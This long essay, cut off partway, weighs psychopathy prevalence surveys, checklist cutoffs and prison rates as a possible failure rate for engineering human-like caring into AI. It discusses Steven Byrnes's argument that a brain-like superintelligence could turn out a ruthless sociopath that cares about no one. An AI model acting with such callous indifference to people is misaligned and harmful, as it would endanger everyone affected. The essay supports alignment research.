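# Psychopathy rates as evidence of how reliably evolution produces caring

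## What is psychopathy, and why would its frequency matter for AI?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation. Most measures of it also include impulsive and antisocial behavior. Most of the research comes from prisons and courts, where psychologists assess psychopathy to judge how likely an offender is to be violent or to offend again. The usual estimate is that about one adult in a hundred fits the pattern, including some who have never been in prison.

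Some people who work on AI safety are interested in the estimate that about one person in a hundred is a psychopath. Human beings mostly care about one another, or at least about the people near them, and a common explanation is that natural selection made them that way. If one person in a hundred still lacks this capacity, that looks like a failure rate, and engineers hoping to build the same capacity into a machine would like to know such a rate beforehand. Whether the estimate can be used this way depends first on whom psychologists count as psychopaths.

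### The clinical picture and the checklist

According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), a review of surveys from the Complutense University of Madrid, the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley took a key step towards the modern concept of psychopathy in the 1940s. Cleckley defined psychopaths by their personality rather than by crime. The person he described feels little emotion, and no nervousness, remorse, shame or love. Yet he seems normal, even charming and intelligent, and has none of the delusions that would lead a doctor to suspect illness. He lies, drifts without a plan, puts himself first and has sex without attachment. He may do all this without ever breaking a law, and on Cleckley's account many criminals are not psychopaths.

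The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare built on Cleckley's portrait to create the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), published in 1991. Forensic psychologists now treat it as the standard measure of psychopathy. A rater interviews the subject, following a loose script, and reads any prison, court or hospital files on him, because a habitual liar's account of himself is unreliable. The rater then scores 20 items, giving each a 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some degree, and 2 if it clearly applies, for a total between 0 and 40.

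Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann sorted 18 of the items into four groups called facets. The table uses the list from *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions that used the German version of the checklist.

| Facet | What the rater looks for | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | lack of remorse or guilt, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
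| Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Antisocial | poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, many kinds of crime | 10 |
| Outside the facets | promiscuous sex, a run of short marriages | 4 |

Researchers group the interpersonal and affective facets as Factor 1, which represents the core of the personality, and the lifestyle and antisocial facets as Factor 2, which represents social deviance. The affective items bear most directly on whether other people's feelings matter to the person, and they account for 8 of the 40 points.

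Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. For instance, only people who have been sentenced can score on the item about revoked release. A full rating also takes a lot of time and needs files that rarely exist for people outside institutions. In 1995, Stephen Hart and colleagues published a quicker screening version, the PCL:SV, with 12 items and scores from 0 to 24. Raters can complete it without consulting other records, which makes it easier to use with the general public.

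### Where the line falls

To count psychopaths, researchers have to choose a cut-off score. The usual cut-off is 30 on the PCL-R and 18 on the PCL:SV, each three-quarters of the maximum, and anyone who scores at or above it counts as a psychopath. Researchers who use the PCL:SV with offenders often add a second cut-off at 13, a little over half of the maximum. They call people who score 13 to 17 subclinical, meaning that they show much of the pattern without reaching the full cut-off.

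These cutoffs are conventions, and they vary between studies. Some researchers use 25 on the PCL-R to mark subclinical psychopathy. Others use 25 for high psychopathy when they have files but no interview, because file-only ratings tend to be slightly low for people at the top of the scale, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, a study of a treatment programme for sexual offenders. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden, reports that some researchers doubt that 30 suits Europeans and have proposed 25 instead. So a man who scores 27 may be above the cutoff in one study, in a middle band in another and below the cutoff in a third.

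Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. Studies that search test scores for a natural break between psychopaths and everyone else generally support a continuum, and a PCL-R total expresses how closely someone resembles a typical case. A cutoff of 30 is therefore more like the height at which we start to call a man tall than like a positive test for an infection. Lowering it increases the number of people counted as psychopaths. If psychopaths were a separate kind of person, the exact cutoff would matter less, because few people would score near it.

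Psychopathy is easily confused with two related terms. Antisocial personality disorder is a diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, based mainly on a record of bad conduct. The Madrid reviewers treated it as distinct from psychopathy and excluded a survey that measured it instead of psychopathy. "Sociopath" has no agreed technical meaning today, but writers on AI tend to use it, usually to mean roughly the kind of person Cleckley described.

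### Carrying a rate from one group to another

A base rate is how often something happens in a reference group. People use it as a starting estimate for a new case they know little about. Suppose a builder promises a town a swimming pool in eighteen months. Besides checking the plans for possible problems, the council could look up forty pools in other towns. If fourteen of them opened at least half a year late, it could start from a 35% chance that its own pool will too. It would then lower that estimate a little because this builder has a good record, and perhaps raise it again because the site lies over an old mine.

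The difficulty is choosing which pools to count. If the council counts only pools on former industrial land, it might find nine late out of twelve and start from a 75% chance of delay. Both counts are correct, and which one to use depends on what makes pools late and whether the same causes will apply this time. If the new pool arrives from a factory in finished sections, the trouble forty other towns had with pouring concrete is weak evidence about whether it will be late.

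People who write about AI disagree about which minds to use as a guide to what future AI will be like. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, holds a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The optimist argues that close to 100% of the minds we know, which are humans and large language models (the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots), are not ruthless sociopaths, so we have no reason to expect a future mind to be one. Byrnes replies that minds are not picked at random. Each comes from a particular process, and AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do. He says that expecting the AI he worries about to resemble a language model because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because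 both are animals. The argument from psychopathy draws on the same human population as the optimist does, but it starts from the small minority the optimist disregards.

### The proposal to copy human social instincts

Byrnes worries about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and chooses by the same principles as the human brain. His ideas about how to make one safe start from a division of the brain into two parts, which he describes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he last revised in January 2026.

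Byrnes calls the larger part, over 90% of the brain by volume, the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start out random, so it produces nothing useful early in life, before experience has shaped them. The smaller part is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, whose circuits the genome lays down in some detail. Some of these circuits act directly, such as those that cause goosebumps when the skin is cold. Others signal to the Learning Subsystem that what just happened was good or bad, and over the years these signals determine what it learns to pursue. In a comparison he admits is too simple, Byrnes describes a human brainstem that rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts in the autumn. The learning machinery is roughly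 the same in both animals.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses the same arrangement. A piece of code called the reward function decides what counts as good or bad, and the same learning algorithm will master chess or Go depending on what that code rewards. In Byrnes's account, innate drives are the human reward function. They are much cruder than conscious goals. A person may want to get out of debt, but nothing in the brainstem represents debt, and the wish grows out of innate drives and a great deal of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports the two-part picture, and its author had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. The picture remains one reading of the neuroscience, and Byrnes calls his more detailed account of the social circuits a sketch.

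Social instincts are the innate drives, such as sympathy and the wish for approval, that make other people's feelings matter to a person. Byrnes argues that a mind can be generally intelligent without the usual set of them, and his main evidence is the high-functioning sociopath. He says he has known a couple of such people well. They understood language, mathematics and science and carried out elaborate plans. They could have passed a quiz on what is honourable, but honour did not motivate them. Byrnes concludes that engineers who reproduce only the learning part of the brain, with whatever reward suits their business, could end up with something very capable that cares about no one. If they want it to care, he argues, they must find out how the human drives work and build them in.

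Byrnes uses the term "social-instinct AGI" for a machine whose makers reverse-engineer the brain circuits behind human sympathy and morality, edit them where they can, and write the result into its reward function. The makers would not need to specify the machine's goals one by one. Their confidence would come from knowing that these circuits help give people decent goals, at least some of the time.

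Byrnes names the drives he would start from in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a later and more detailed statement. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it feel good when people we like or admire think well of us, and he believes pride and the habit of following norms grow out of it. He also describes one drive that makes an enemy's suffering pleasant and another that makes it rewarding to provoke enemies, and he thinks engineers can and should leave both out. He does not want an exact copy of human drives in any case, partly because a machine would not grow up in a human body and a human culture.

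In the comments on another of Byrnes's essays, *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, a reader asked whether very weak Approval Reward explains sociopaths. Byrnes replied "Basically yes" and added Sympathy Reward. On this theory, psychopaths have a working human learning system, but the two drives that engineers would most want to copy are very weak or absent. This is a conjecture about the brain, and nobody has measured these rewards in a psychopath. But it explains why someone interested in social-instinct AGI might ask how common psychopaths are.

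### The inference in four steps

The argument from psychopathy closely resembles one in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence. According to the page, if we imagine natural selection as an engineer who wanted a species that reliably pursues one outcome, the wide differences between people's values are "a bad sign", since engineers want repeatable results. That passage is about human values in general and includes no rate, whereas the argument from psychopathy uses one. Each step of the argument from psychopathy depends on an unstated assumption.

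1. Selection favoured caring. Our ancestors lived in groups and needed allies, people with social instincts left more descendants than people without them, and so the instincts spread. Byrnes takes a view of this kind when he writes that evolution went out of its way to make humans non-ruthless. The assumption is that selection acted on caring itself, and did so steadily, for nearly everyone. Perhaps it acted on something that caring merely came along with. *Human Values Are Contingent* contains a guess of that sort, that empathy began as a side effect of using one's own brain to predict what other people would do.

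2. About 1% of people lack it. The number comes from surveys with Hare's checklists. To use it here one has to assume that the surveys are sound, and also that a person above the cut-off is a person who does not care, while a person below it is one who does.

3. So even a very long search leaves about 1% failures. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years of human life in which to remove the uncaring, and they are still here. The reasoning assumes that selection was working against psychopathy all that time and could not finish the job. The Conversation's *Psychopaths*, an article by a researcher on the subject, starts from the same expectation: if the traits are harmful and partly genetic, they ought to become rarer over the generations. The article goes on to treat their survival as a puzzle, which is a different thing from treating it as a residue of error.

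4. So engineered copies should be expected to fail at least as often. Here the base rate passes from people to machines, and the argument assumes that people are the right reference group for machines built on human lines. "At least" assumes in addition that engineers will do no better than evolution did, on the ground that they will have had far less time and only a partial understanding of the circuits they are copying. It also takes for granted that machines would fail as people do, one here and one there, although engineers would be installing the same reward function in every copy.

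## How common is psychopathy in the general population?

The estimate that one adult in a hundred is a psychopath is older than the surveys people now cite for it. In his popular 1993 book *Without Conscience*, Hare wrote that North America had at least two million psychopaths and New York City as many as 100,000. He called these estimates conservative and said psychopathy was about as common as schizophrenia. He gave no source in that passage, and the two numbers imply different rates. The United States and Canada together had a little under 290 million people at the time, so two million is about 0.7% of the population, or closer to 1% of adults. New York had about 7.3 million people, so 100,000 is about 1.4%.

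The 1% figure changed as others repeated it. In 1998 Hare wrote that psychopaths made up "perhaps 1% of the general population". In 2012 an article in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*, citing Hare, put the rate at about 1% of men. In 2018 Michael McCaul, a Texas congressman, relied on the FBI article when he told a television interviewer that 1 in 100 people are sociopaths. His version included women again and used a different name for the condition.

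For *Michael McCaul says 1 in 100 people is a sociopath*, an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Selby (2018) wrote to Hare about the 1% figure. Hare replied that he had offered it many years earlier as an informed guess, and that it had held up in later studies. He added that one could say only that "around 1% of the male population would receive a score of 30" on the full checklist, or 18 on the short one. If the rate among women is lower, as most researchers expect, then the rate for all adults must be below 1%. Hare also distinguished psychopaths from sociopaths, who he thinks can feel remorse. He expected sociopaths to be fairly common but knew of no survey that had counted them.

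"Informed guess" is a fair description of Hare's 1993 estimate, since his own research was on prisoners. The three oldest general-population surveys that the Madrid reviewers found for *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* date from 1994 and 1995. The reviewers describe the methods of two of them as open to criticism. One was a Swedish study of mental disorders in general, and the other measured a pattern called "aberrant self-promotion". So when Hare wrote "perhaps 1%" in 1998, he had very little to check it against besides the small comparison group of people with no criminal or psychiatric history in the manual for the short checklist.

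The guess is still in use. A critic of the diagnosis told The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, that researchers usually claim a rate of 1%, or 4 million people in North America. That is twice Hare's original number, partly because the population has grown since 1993 and partly because the newer figure takes 1% of everybody, including children.

### The British household survey

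The most direct test of Hare's guess came from Britain. In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), the forensic psychiatrist Jeremy Coid and four colleagues, including Hare, used the PCL:SV, the short checklist, to rate 638 people aged 16 to 74 living in households in England, Wales and Scotland. According to the abstract, no one had previously used a standard instrument to measure psychopathy in a representative sample of the general population. The survey had two phases. In this design, researchers ask a large sample brief questions, select some of those people for a longer assessment, and then weight the results so that the smaller group represents the larger one.

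They found a prevalence of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance in who was sampled. The estimate rests on about four of the 638 people in the sample, though the actual number may have been slightly different because the results were weighted. The interval corresponds to between one and ten people. If slightly harsher ratings had put two more people over the threshold, the published rate would have been about half again as high.

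The 0.6% also refers to the lower, subclinical cut-off of 13, whereas Hare's 1% refers to the stricter cut-off of 18. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, a later paper by the Madrid group (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), gives rates for two community surveys that used the short checklist. At a score of 18 or more, the rates were 0.1% in the British survey and 0.2% in one that Craig Neumann and Hare published in 2008. In a sample of 638, either rate amounts to about one person.

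The British result therefore supports Hare's figure less well than it seems to. At the cut-off Hare had in mind, the survey found perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the rate he guessed. The survey is often quoted as finding that a little under 1% of people are psychopaths, which makes the two figures look closer than they are.

Some of the gap may come from people the survey missed. A household survey leaves out prisons, hostels and psychiatric wards, and Coid's team noted that psychopathy is much more common among prisoners, homeless people and psychiatric patients. But prisoners are a small share of the population, roughly 0.7% of adults even in the United States. If 15.7% of them reach the cut-off, the rate for male prisoners in the checklist's manual, they add about 0.1 percentage points to the national figure. That would roughly double an estimate of 0.1% but raise an estimate of 1% by only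 about a tenth.

The survey may also have failed to identify some of the psychopaths it interviewed. Without files, a rater has little to check a charming but untruthful account against. Nobody knows how many psychopaths go undetected this way, but any who do would lower the measured rate. The rate would also be too low if psychopaths were more likely than other people to refuse an interview.

### Sixteen samples and an average

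The Madrid review is the most thorough attempt to combine the surveys. It covers 15 studies with 16 separate samples, 11,497 adults in all. Its meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise studies, found a pooled prevalence of 4.5%, several times Hare's figure. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The review also pooled subsets of the samples separately.

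| Samples pooled | Prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| Rated with a Hare checklist | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Measured in other ways, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |
| Men (six studies) | 7.9% | 1.6% to 15.8% |
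| Women (same group of studies) | 2.9% | 0.5% to 5.9% |

An average of this kind is most useful when the studies measure the same quantity and differ mainly by chance. Meta-analysts check this with a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the pooled one, allowing for sample size. If the 16 samples differed only by chance, Q would be about 15, one less than the number of samples, but it was 575. A second statistic, I-squared, expresses the excess as a share of the total, which here is (575 − 15) / 575, or 97.4%. Nearly all the spread between the surveys therefore comes from real differences in whom they tested and how, rather than from chance.

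The pooled rate of 4.5% is hard to interpret because it is an average over the groups that researchers happened to test, and it does not describe the adults of any country. Seven of the 16 samples were university students, whom psychologists test because they are easy to recruit, and three came from organisations. Three more studies of managers would have raised the pooled rate even if psychopathy were no more common in the population.

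The figure for organisations is the weakest. It rests on 668 people in three studies, and the reviewers advise caution. Company samples can also be highly selected. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), for example, studied 203 corporate professionals whose employers had picked them for management development programmes. They are unlikely to be typical even of their own companies. A high rate of psychopathy among them might be evidence about who gets promoted, but it would be very weak evidence of how common psychopathy is.

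### How the instrument sets the rate

The gap between 1.2% with Hare's checklists and 5.4% with other instruments comes partly from how researchers decide who counts as a psychopath. Nine of the 15 studies used self-report questionnaires, most commonly the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Hare's own Self-Report Psychopathy scale. Several of the questionnaires have no validated cutoff score, so researchers have to invent a rule.

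One such rule is to count everyone who scores at least 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. On a bell-shaped distribution, about 6.7% of people always score that high. As Sanz-García and colleagues point out, a study with this rule will therefore report a prevalence of around 6.7% however common psychopathy is. The same rule applied to height would classify about 6.7% of people as giants in any population. A rate well above 6.7%, such as the 21% in one study of company staff, can arise if the average comes from some other group. It then shows that the staff scored higher than that group, but not how many of them are psychopaths.

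Hare's cut-off is a convention too, but it does not move with the average. It is a score of 30 out of 40, equivalent to 15 items that fully apply. If everyone in a country became kinder, fewer people would reach that score, but 6.7% would still meet the 1.5-deviation rule if researchers recalculated the average.

The type of instrument may not explain the whole gap. When the Madrid reviewers included both instrument and sample type in one statistical model, sample type still had a clear effect, while the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent effect of questionnaires could therefore come from testing students, and it is difficult to separate the two with 16 samples.

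Hare's checklists give the more relevant rate for the argument about failures of caring, since the familiar 1% is a claim about people who would score 30 or 18 on them. The checklist rate is 1.2%, but the interval around it runs from zero to 3.7%. The true rate cannot be zero, since Hare and others have met psychopaths. The reviewers calculated the interval on a scale that makes very small percentages easier to average, then converted it back. It reaches zero because there were only five checklist studies, each found few cases or none, and their results differed. Together, the five studies cannot distinguish a rate of 1.2% from one too low for surveys of their size to detect.

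Small surveys often give imprecise estimates of how common a rare condition is. If exactly 1% of a population were psychopaths, a survey of 300 people would still miss them all about one time in twenty, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. To estimate a true rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, researchers would need to interview a random sample of about 9,500 people. The 16 samples together contained slightly more people than that, but most of them only filled in a questionnaire.

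The Madrid group later narrowed the checklist studies to three that had community samples and used the strict cut-off. The rates were 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, and the weighted average was 0.27%, or about one adult in 370. The 0.9% rate came from an all-male sample.

### Men and women

In the pooled surveys, men were more than twice as likely as women to count as psychopaths (7.9% of men and 2.9% of women). The difference was statistically significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely and only six studies contributed. Both rates look high next to the other estimates because several of those six studies used questionnaires or tested students. The ratio of men to women is more informative than either rate, and it agrees with studies of prisoners, where men also score above the cut-off more often.

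Community surveys are less clear about sex differences. The British survey found no significant difference, but with only about four cases it was unlikely to detect one. The Spanish study of 2022 counted clinical and subclinical cases together to get larger numbers, and still found similar rates in men and women under each of its six definitions. Under the definition modelled on Hare's checklist, the rate was 1.0% in men and 2.6% in women, a difference that could be due to chance.

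Psychopathy is probably more common in men than in women, but how much more common is uncertain. The size of the difference affects the single figure that people quote for all adults. If 1% of men and 0.4% of women reach the cut-off, that figure is 0.7%.

### Newer evidence and places outside the West

The main newer evidence is the Spanish study by Sanz-García and colleagues. They reused answers that 682 adults had given between 2002 and 2004 to the NEO PI-R, a 240-item personality questionnaire, rather than giving anyone a psychopathy test. The questionnaire measures five broad dimensions, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and 30 narrower traits within them. The researchers translated each of four leading models of psychopathy, and two summaries of the research, into a list of these narrower traits. The list for Hare's model, for instance, includes low altruism, low modesty,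 low warmth and high excitement-seeking.

Hare's model counted a person as a clinical case if they were at least one standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on 9 of 12 traits, including at least one from each of Hare's four facets. Most of the other definitions also required about three-quarters of the listed traits. Across the definitions, clinical rates ranged from 0% to 1.0% and averaged 0.55%, which again comes to about four people. Subclinical psychopathy, which required about 60% of the traits, averaged 1.65%.

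The six definitions agree well, considering that only two traits, altruism and dutifulness, appeared in all of them. But the low rates depend partly on how many extreme traits the researchers chose to require. About 16% of people are at least one standard deviation from the mean in a given direction on any one trait. If the 12 traits were independent, only about one person in 100,000 would be that extreme on at least nine of them. The study found about four in a thousand, so the traits do tend to occur together. Requiring seven traits instead of nine roughly quadrupled the number of people who counted as psychopaths.

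The sample has weaknesses too. Psychology students recruited their own relatives and friends, so it probably included few people who had fallen out with their whole family. The participants also described themselves in written self-reports. The result fits the low British figure, but it is too indirect to change the estimate much.

All 16 samples in the Madrid review came from North America, Britain, Australia or mainland Europe, so its percentages don't cover Asia, Africa or Latin America. The reviewers considered a much broader study by Neumann and colleagues (2012), which collected questionnaire answers from 33,016 people in 58 countries and found that levels of psychopathic traits differed between world regions. The reviewers left it out because it set no cutoff for counting someone as a psychopath, so its results can't be used to calculate a prevalence. Hare wrote that psychopaths exist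 in every race and culture, which may well be true, but these surveys don't show whether they are equally common everywhere.

### A wider count

Antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from a record of bad conduct, covers many of the same people as psychopathy. According to the American psychiatric manual, surveys have found it in 0.2% to 3.3% of people. The top of that range is more than three times Hare's figure. This is expected, since the diagnosis doesn't require charm or shallow emotion. The bottom is as low as the strictest counts of psychopathy, because these surveys also differ in whom they questioned and how.

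A figure of 3% could serve as the highest defensible estimate of how many people treat others badly. It measures persistent bad conduct, and many of the people it includes would score well below 30 on Hare's checklist.

### The range that the surveys support

In checklist surveys of adults living in ordinary households in Western countries, between 0.1% and 0.9% score at or above the usual cut-off, and the two surveys that included both sexes are at the bottom of that range. At the lower cut-off of 13 on the short checklist, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.2%. Counting people in prison, and skilled liars whom the raters failed to spot, would raise both figures by an unknown but probably modest amount. The surveys are so small that a true rate of 2% at the lower cut-off would not be very surprising. The 4.5% from the meta-analysis is not a good estimate of the rate at either cut-off.

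Scott Lilienfeld, a psychologist at Emory University, told Selby that the 1% figure "may be defensible, although it is also oversimplified". It is easier to defend at the lower cut-off than at the one Hare had in mind, where it is probably too high. A reasonable starting range for a failure rate is roughly 0.1% to somewhat over 1%, with the spread depending mostly on the researcher's choice of cut-off.

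## Why is psychopathy so much more common in prison?

Psychologists find a much higher rate of psychopathy in prisons than in the general population. Among North American men in prison, between 15% and 25% usually score 30 or more on the PCL-R. People often compare such figures with the 1% rate of psychopathy in the general population. How much these figures show about how many people lack concern for others depends on which prisoners the researchers rated and how those prisoners came to be in prison.

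### Whom the researchers rated

Hare published two of the best-known figures, in the 1991 and 2003 editions of the checklist's manual. Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, used data on the men in the 2003 edition to test whether psychopaths are a separate kind of person. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*, rated a national sample, and Fox and DeLisi (2019), in *Psychopathic killers*, combined 29 samples of homicide offenders. The table counts people who scored 30 or more on the checklist.

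| Group | People | Share at 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Men in Canadian prisons, 1991 manual | 1,200 | 25% |
| Men in Canadian and American prisons, 2003 manual | 5,408 | 15.7% |
| The same men, complete ratings only | 4,865 | 19% |
| Men in prison in England and Wales | 391 | 7.7% |
| Women in prison in England and Wales | 105 | 1.9% |
| Homicide offenders, several countries | 2,603 | 27.8% |

The 15.7% rate for the full group of 5,408 men is inconsistent with the count by Guay and colleagues. They left out 543 men who were missing a rating on at least one item, and counted 927 psychopaths among the rest. But 15.7% of 5,408 is 849, and leaving men out cannot raise the count. Even if none of the 543 would have scored 30 or more, the rate for the full group should be about 17%. Either the manual and the later paper use different scores, or one of them contains an error.

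The 5,408 men are also not a random sample of prisoners. They come from 15 separate studies, many of them in medium-security prisons. They include 322 volunteers for research projects, 60 rapists, and 172 men in a forensic psychiatric institution, most of whom were in a programme for violent offenders. Only one of the 15 samples was chosen to be representative. It consisted of 1,640 men arriving at a reception centre of the Canadian prison service, and their average score was 19.3, against 21.9 for the whole collection. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 10% would reach 30. That estimate is probably a little low, because the same method gives 15% for the whole collection, where Guay and colleagues counted 19%.

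The British survey avoids most of this selection. In 1997 the Office for National Statistics sampled prisoners from all 131 prisons in England and Wales and interviewed 3,142. Psychiatrists and psychologists then tried to examine a random subsample of 661. They reached 505, and the results cover 496. The 7.7% rate for men has a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 10.9%, and the 1.9% rate for women comes from two women who reached the cut-off. Women in North American prisons reach it more often. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* gives a rate of 10.3% for the women in Hare's 2003 manual and estimates an average of 10% to 12% across studies of female offenders.

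Fox and DeLisi's rate for homicide offenders is the highest in the table, but the offenders' average score was 21.2, slightly below the average for the ordinary North American prisoners in Hare's collection. More of the killers were at the top of the scale, even though their average was no higher. This may be partly because some samples consisted entirely of killers with psychosis and others entirely of killers with psychopathy. The University of South Florida, where Fox taught, compared the 21.2 with an average of 5.2 for American adults in its account of the study. That comparison makes homicide look far more closely tied to psychopathy than a comparison with other prisoners would.

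### Why North American and European rates differ

The gap between North America and Europe is partly due to which prisons researchers studied. In North America they have mostly worked in medium- and high-security prisons, which hold more people with serious records and bad conduct in custody. In England and Wales, men and women in open prisons, the least secure kind, averaged 6.3 on the checklist, while those in local prisons and the most secure ones averaged 14.6. A sample without open prisons will therefore have a higher average. The estimate of about 10% for the representative Canadian sample is within the confidence interval for British men.

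Some of the gap remains, mainly in the personality ratings. On Factor 1, the personality items, the Canadian men averaged 7.5 out of 16 and the men in England and Wales about 4.5. On Factor 2, the conduct items, they averaged 10.1 and 9.1 out of 20. So the two groups had behaved similarly, but the Canadians came across as much colder and more manipulative. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian federal system takes men with sentences of two years or more, while the British survey included people awaiting trial.

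David Cooke and Christine Michie, who studied Scottish prisoners, thought the checklist itself was responsible. They used item response theory, which estimates how much of a trait a person must have before a rater gives a point on a particular item. They concluded that Scottish prisoners need more of the trait than North Americans before some of the features become visible. On that view, a score of 30 in North America is equivalent to a lower score in Scotland, so they proposed a Scottish cut-off of 25, which Cooke and others later raised to 28. Daniel Bolt, Hare and Neumann repeated the analysis with different items as the fixed point of comparison and found that an adjustment of half a point was enough.

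Coid and colleagues describe this dispute and kept the cut-off at 30. They note that Cooke's survey of Scottish prisons found only half the rate among sentenced men that they found in England and Wales. Such a large difference between neighbouring countries is hard to explain by a single divide between continents. Cooke and Michie suggested that Scottish psychopaths tend to move away. In the English and Welsh survey, prisoners born in Scotland did have longer and more varied criminal records than those born in England, but they scored much the same on the personality disorders most closely linked to psychopathy.

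German researchers have also found few high scorers in their samples. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* reports that only 26% of a German forensic sample reached 25 points, so its researchers included men who scored 20 or more. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one of 35 men reached 30.

European societies may also discourage psychopathic traits more effectively than North American ones. If so, ordinary Europeans should show fewer of these traits, but the little evidence available points the other way. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a large community survey, Europeans reported slightly more psychopathic traits than North Americans did. The respondents were online volunteers, so their scores are weak evidence of either continent's true average, but they don't support the idea that Europe has fewer psychopaths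 to imprison.

### Courts select for conduct

Whatever the exact rate, psychopathy is more common in prisons everywhere than in the general population. The simplest reason is that courts imprison people for doing what psychopaths tend to do. Someone who acts on impulse, lies easily and feels no guilt is more likely to steal or assault someone, and more likely to do it again after a warning.

In the British survey, prisoners with higher scores had first appeared in court at a younger age and had been in prison more often. Once inside, they spent more time in solitary confinement and had more days added to their sentences. These differences raise the rate that a survey finds, because a man who serves five sentences is more likely to be inside on the day the researchers arrive than a man who serves one, and extra days keep him there longer.

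The rate of psychopathy in prison also depends on which crimes the law punishes with prison. In England and Wales, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were more likely than others to be serving time for theft and less likely to be there for drug offences. Coid and colleagues suggest that some foreign prisoners had smuggled drugs for the money and were not otherwise involved in crime. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 men, 157 of them psychopaths, and the country then begins to jail drug couriers. If 500 couriers arrive, ten of them psychopaths, the prison's rate falls from 15.7% to 11.1%.

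### The checklist gives points for crime

The other reason psychopathy is more common in prison is how it is scored. Three items in the antisocial facet (juvenile delinquency, revoked release and varied crime) depend on a criminal record, and together they are worth 6 of the 40 points.

Two men could be identical in remorse, empathy and charm, and each score 25 points on the other 17 items. The first has no criminal record. Raters may leave out an item that cannot apply, in his case revoked release, and scale up the rest, which brings his total to about 26. The second was a delinquent at 14, broke the terms of his parole and has convictions for six kinds of offence, so he scores 31 and counts as a psychopath.

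Because the checklist counts crimes, any link between its scores and crime is partly circular. The crime items cannot account for the whole excess in prison, though. If every man in Hare's collection lost the full 6 points from those items, their average would fall from 21.9 to about 16, still three times the average of 5.2 for American adults.

Most of the points come from conduct. Men in England and Wales scored about 45% of the available points on Factor 2, which covers lifestyle and antisocial behavior, and 28% on Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits. A prisoner's total score is therefore a better guide to how he has lived than to how much he cares about other people.

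### How large the excess is

An odds ratio is one way to express the excess. The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In prison, 15.7% of people score above the cut-off, so the odds are 157 to 843, or 0.186. In general-population studies that used Hare's checklists, the pooled rate is 1.2%, so the odds are 12 to 988, or 0.0121. Dividing the prison odds by the general-population odds gives an odds ratio of about 15.

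That number depends heavily on the rate outside prison, which is poorly known. The table repeats the calculation for a rate of 2% and for 0.27%, the average in community surveys that use the strict cut-off. It also shows the result if 1% of adults were in prison. The 1% is assumed, but it is close to the American share in 2006, when about 2.26 million people were in prisons and jails, according to a U.S. Census Bureau table.

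| Rate outside prison | Odds ratio | Rate among all adults | Share of all psychopaths who are in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 69 | 0.42% | 37% |
| 1.2% | 15 | 1.35% | 12% |
| 2% | 9 | 2.14% | 7% |

In the middle row, the prisoners raise the total only to about 1.35%, and about 88% of psychopaths would be living outside.

### The claim that 93% of male psychopaths are in the justice system

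In 2011, by contrast, the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl and the judge Morris Hoffman estimated that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation. If that were right, almost every psychopath would eventually get into trouble with the law, and the law-abiding psychopaths Cleckley described would be very rare.

The estimate that 93% of male psychopaths are under some form of correctional supervision starts from a rate of just under 1% for men outside institutions, which gives a total of 1,150,000 psychopaths. The next step applies an assumed rate of 16%, close to the 15.7% in Hare's manual, to the 6,720,000 men under supervision. That gives 1,075,000 psychopaths, or 93% of the total.

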